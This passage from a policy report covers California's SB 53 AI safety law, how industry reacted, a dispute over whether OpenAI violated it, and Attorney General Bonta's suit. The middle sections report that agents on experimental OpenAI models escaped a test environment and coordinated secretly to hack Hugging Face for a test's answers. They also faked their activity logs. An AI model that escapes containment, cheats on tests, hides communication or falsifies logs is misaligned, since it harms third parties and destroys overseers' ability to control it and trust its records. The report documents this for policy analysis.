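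| CalChamber's coalition | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it, although it too said it would have preferred a federal law.

In an August letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It also warned that a liability regime could push startups out of the state. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as opposition to the law, but Politico reported in 2025 that no major laboratory had publicly opposed the bill. The final law gave OpenAI part of what it wanted by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to accept incident reports made under a federal rule about as strict as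 California's.

After the signing, a16z's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that SB 53 took some account of startups. But he objected that it regulated how companies develop AI and that states, rather than the federal government, would now take the lead. Y Combinator does not seem to have organized anything like its 2024 letter.

These responses suggest that the large developers had objected mainly to SB 1047's liability, audits and penalties. Most of them stopped fighting once those were gone. Their silence may have had other causes, though. Companies that had signed the European code already had to do much of what SB 53 required, so the law would have added little to their obligations. They may also have expected Newsom to sign a bill based on his own group's report.

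The specific provisions seem to have mattered less to a16z and the Chamber of Progress. They had called SB 1047 a threat to startups, but they also opposed SB 53, which exempted almost all startups from its main duties. They objected more consistently to states regulating AI models at all.

### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published safety framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

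OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. But it called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests.

The dispute exposed a weakness in letting companies write their own rules. OpenAI had complied if its reading of its framework was right. Even under the Midas Project's reading, it could have avoided a violation by rewriting the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 required so little.

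The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have penalized anyone under SB 53 since then, but that doesn't show that companies are complying. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local.

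### The attack on Hugging Face

The August hearing was about a more serious event. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company that had joined Mozilla in criticizing SB 1047. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they could coordinate, and about 700 joined the attack.

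Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports of four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

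Nobody died or was injured, so only the last category could have applied. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The category excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. Snow's conclusion therefore depends on the view that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe, which is debatable for a model that had just carried out a cyberattack on its own.

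Wiener said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was probably right about reporting, because the bill did not limit reporting to incidents in which someone was hurt. But an incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument.

Audits might have made a bigger difference. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the attack because OpenAI allowed them to. They could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could not have excluded its safeguards from SB 1047's annual audits, but the first audit could have taken place as late as December 2026, so it might not have prevented the attack.

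The attack changed OpenAI's position more than it changed the views of the members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047. Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna repeated that regulation should be federal.

Newsom's spokesperson defended his record by pointing to SB 53, which she said the state could update as threats changed. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory outside checks, auditors working inside AI companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). SB 1047 had contained versions of most of these measures.

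In mid-November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his accusation that it answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts".

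The suit's title cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta's use of them supports the argument SB 1047's defenders made in 2024 that AI developers could already be sued under existing law. But when he sued, about four months after the attack, he was still trying to find out what had happened. SB 1047's audits and incident reports were supposed to make that easier.

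SB 53 remained in force in early December 2026. Moses reports that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, but the federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53.

### Did companies leave?

No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53 or withheld a model from Californians to avoid it. This is some evidence against the broadest 2024 prediction, that state regulation of frontier AI would by itself drive companies away. OpenAI warned in 2024 that a state law would slow companies down, but two years later it was asking for a stricter one.

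Companies' response to SB 53 is much weaker evidence about SB 1047. SB 53 mostly requires large companies to publish and follow plans like those several of them already had, and its maximum penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A company that tolerated SB 53 might still have moved to escape SB 1047's compulsory audits, or decided not to release a model openly for fear of being sued. NVCA's prediction that small teams would leave is also largely untested, because SB 53 exempts them from nearly everything.

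Moving out of California has also become less useful. Ziosi notes that New York and Illinois have since passed laws modeled on SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. a16z had worried that SB 1047 would set a precedent for other states, but the weaker SB 53 set one instead.
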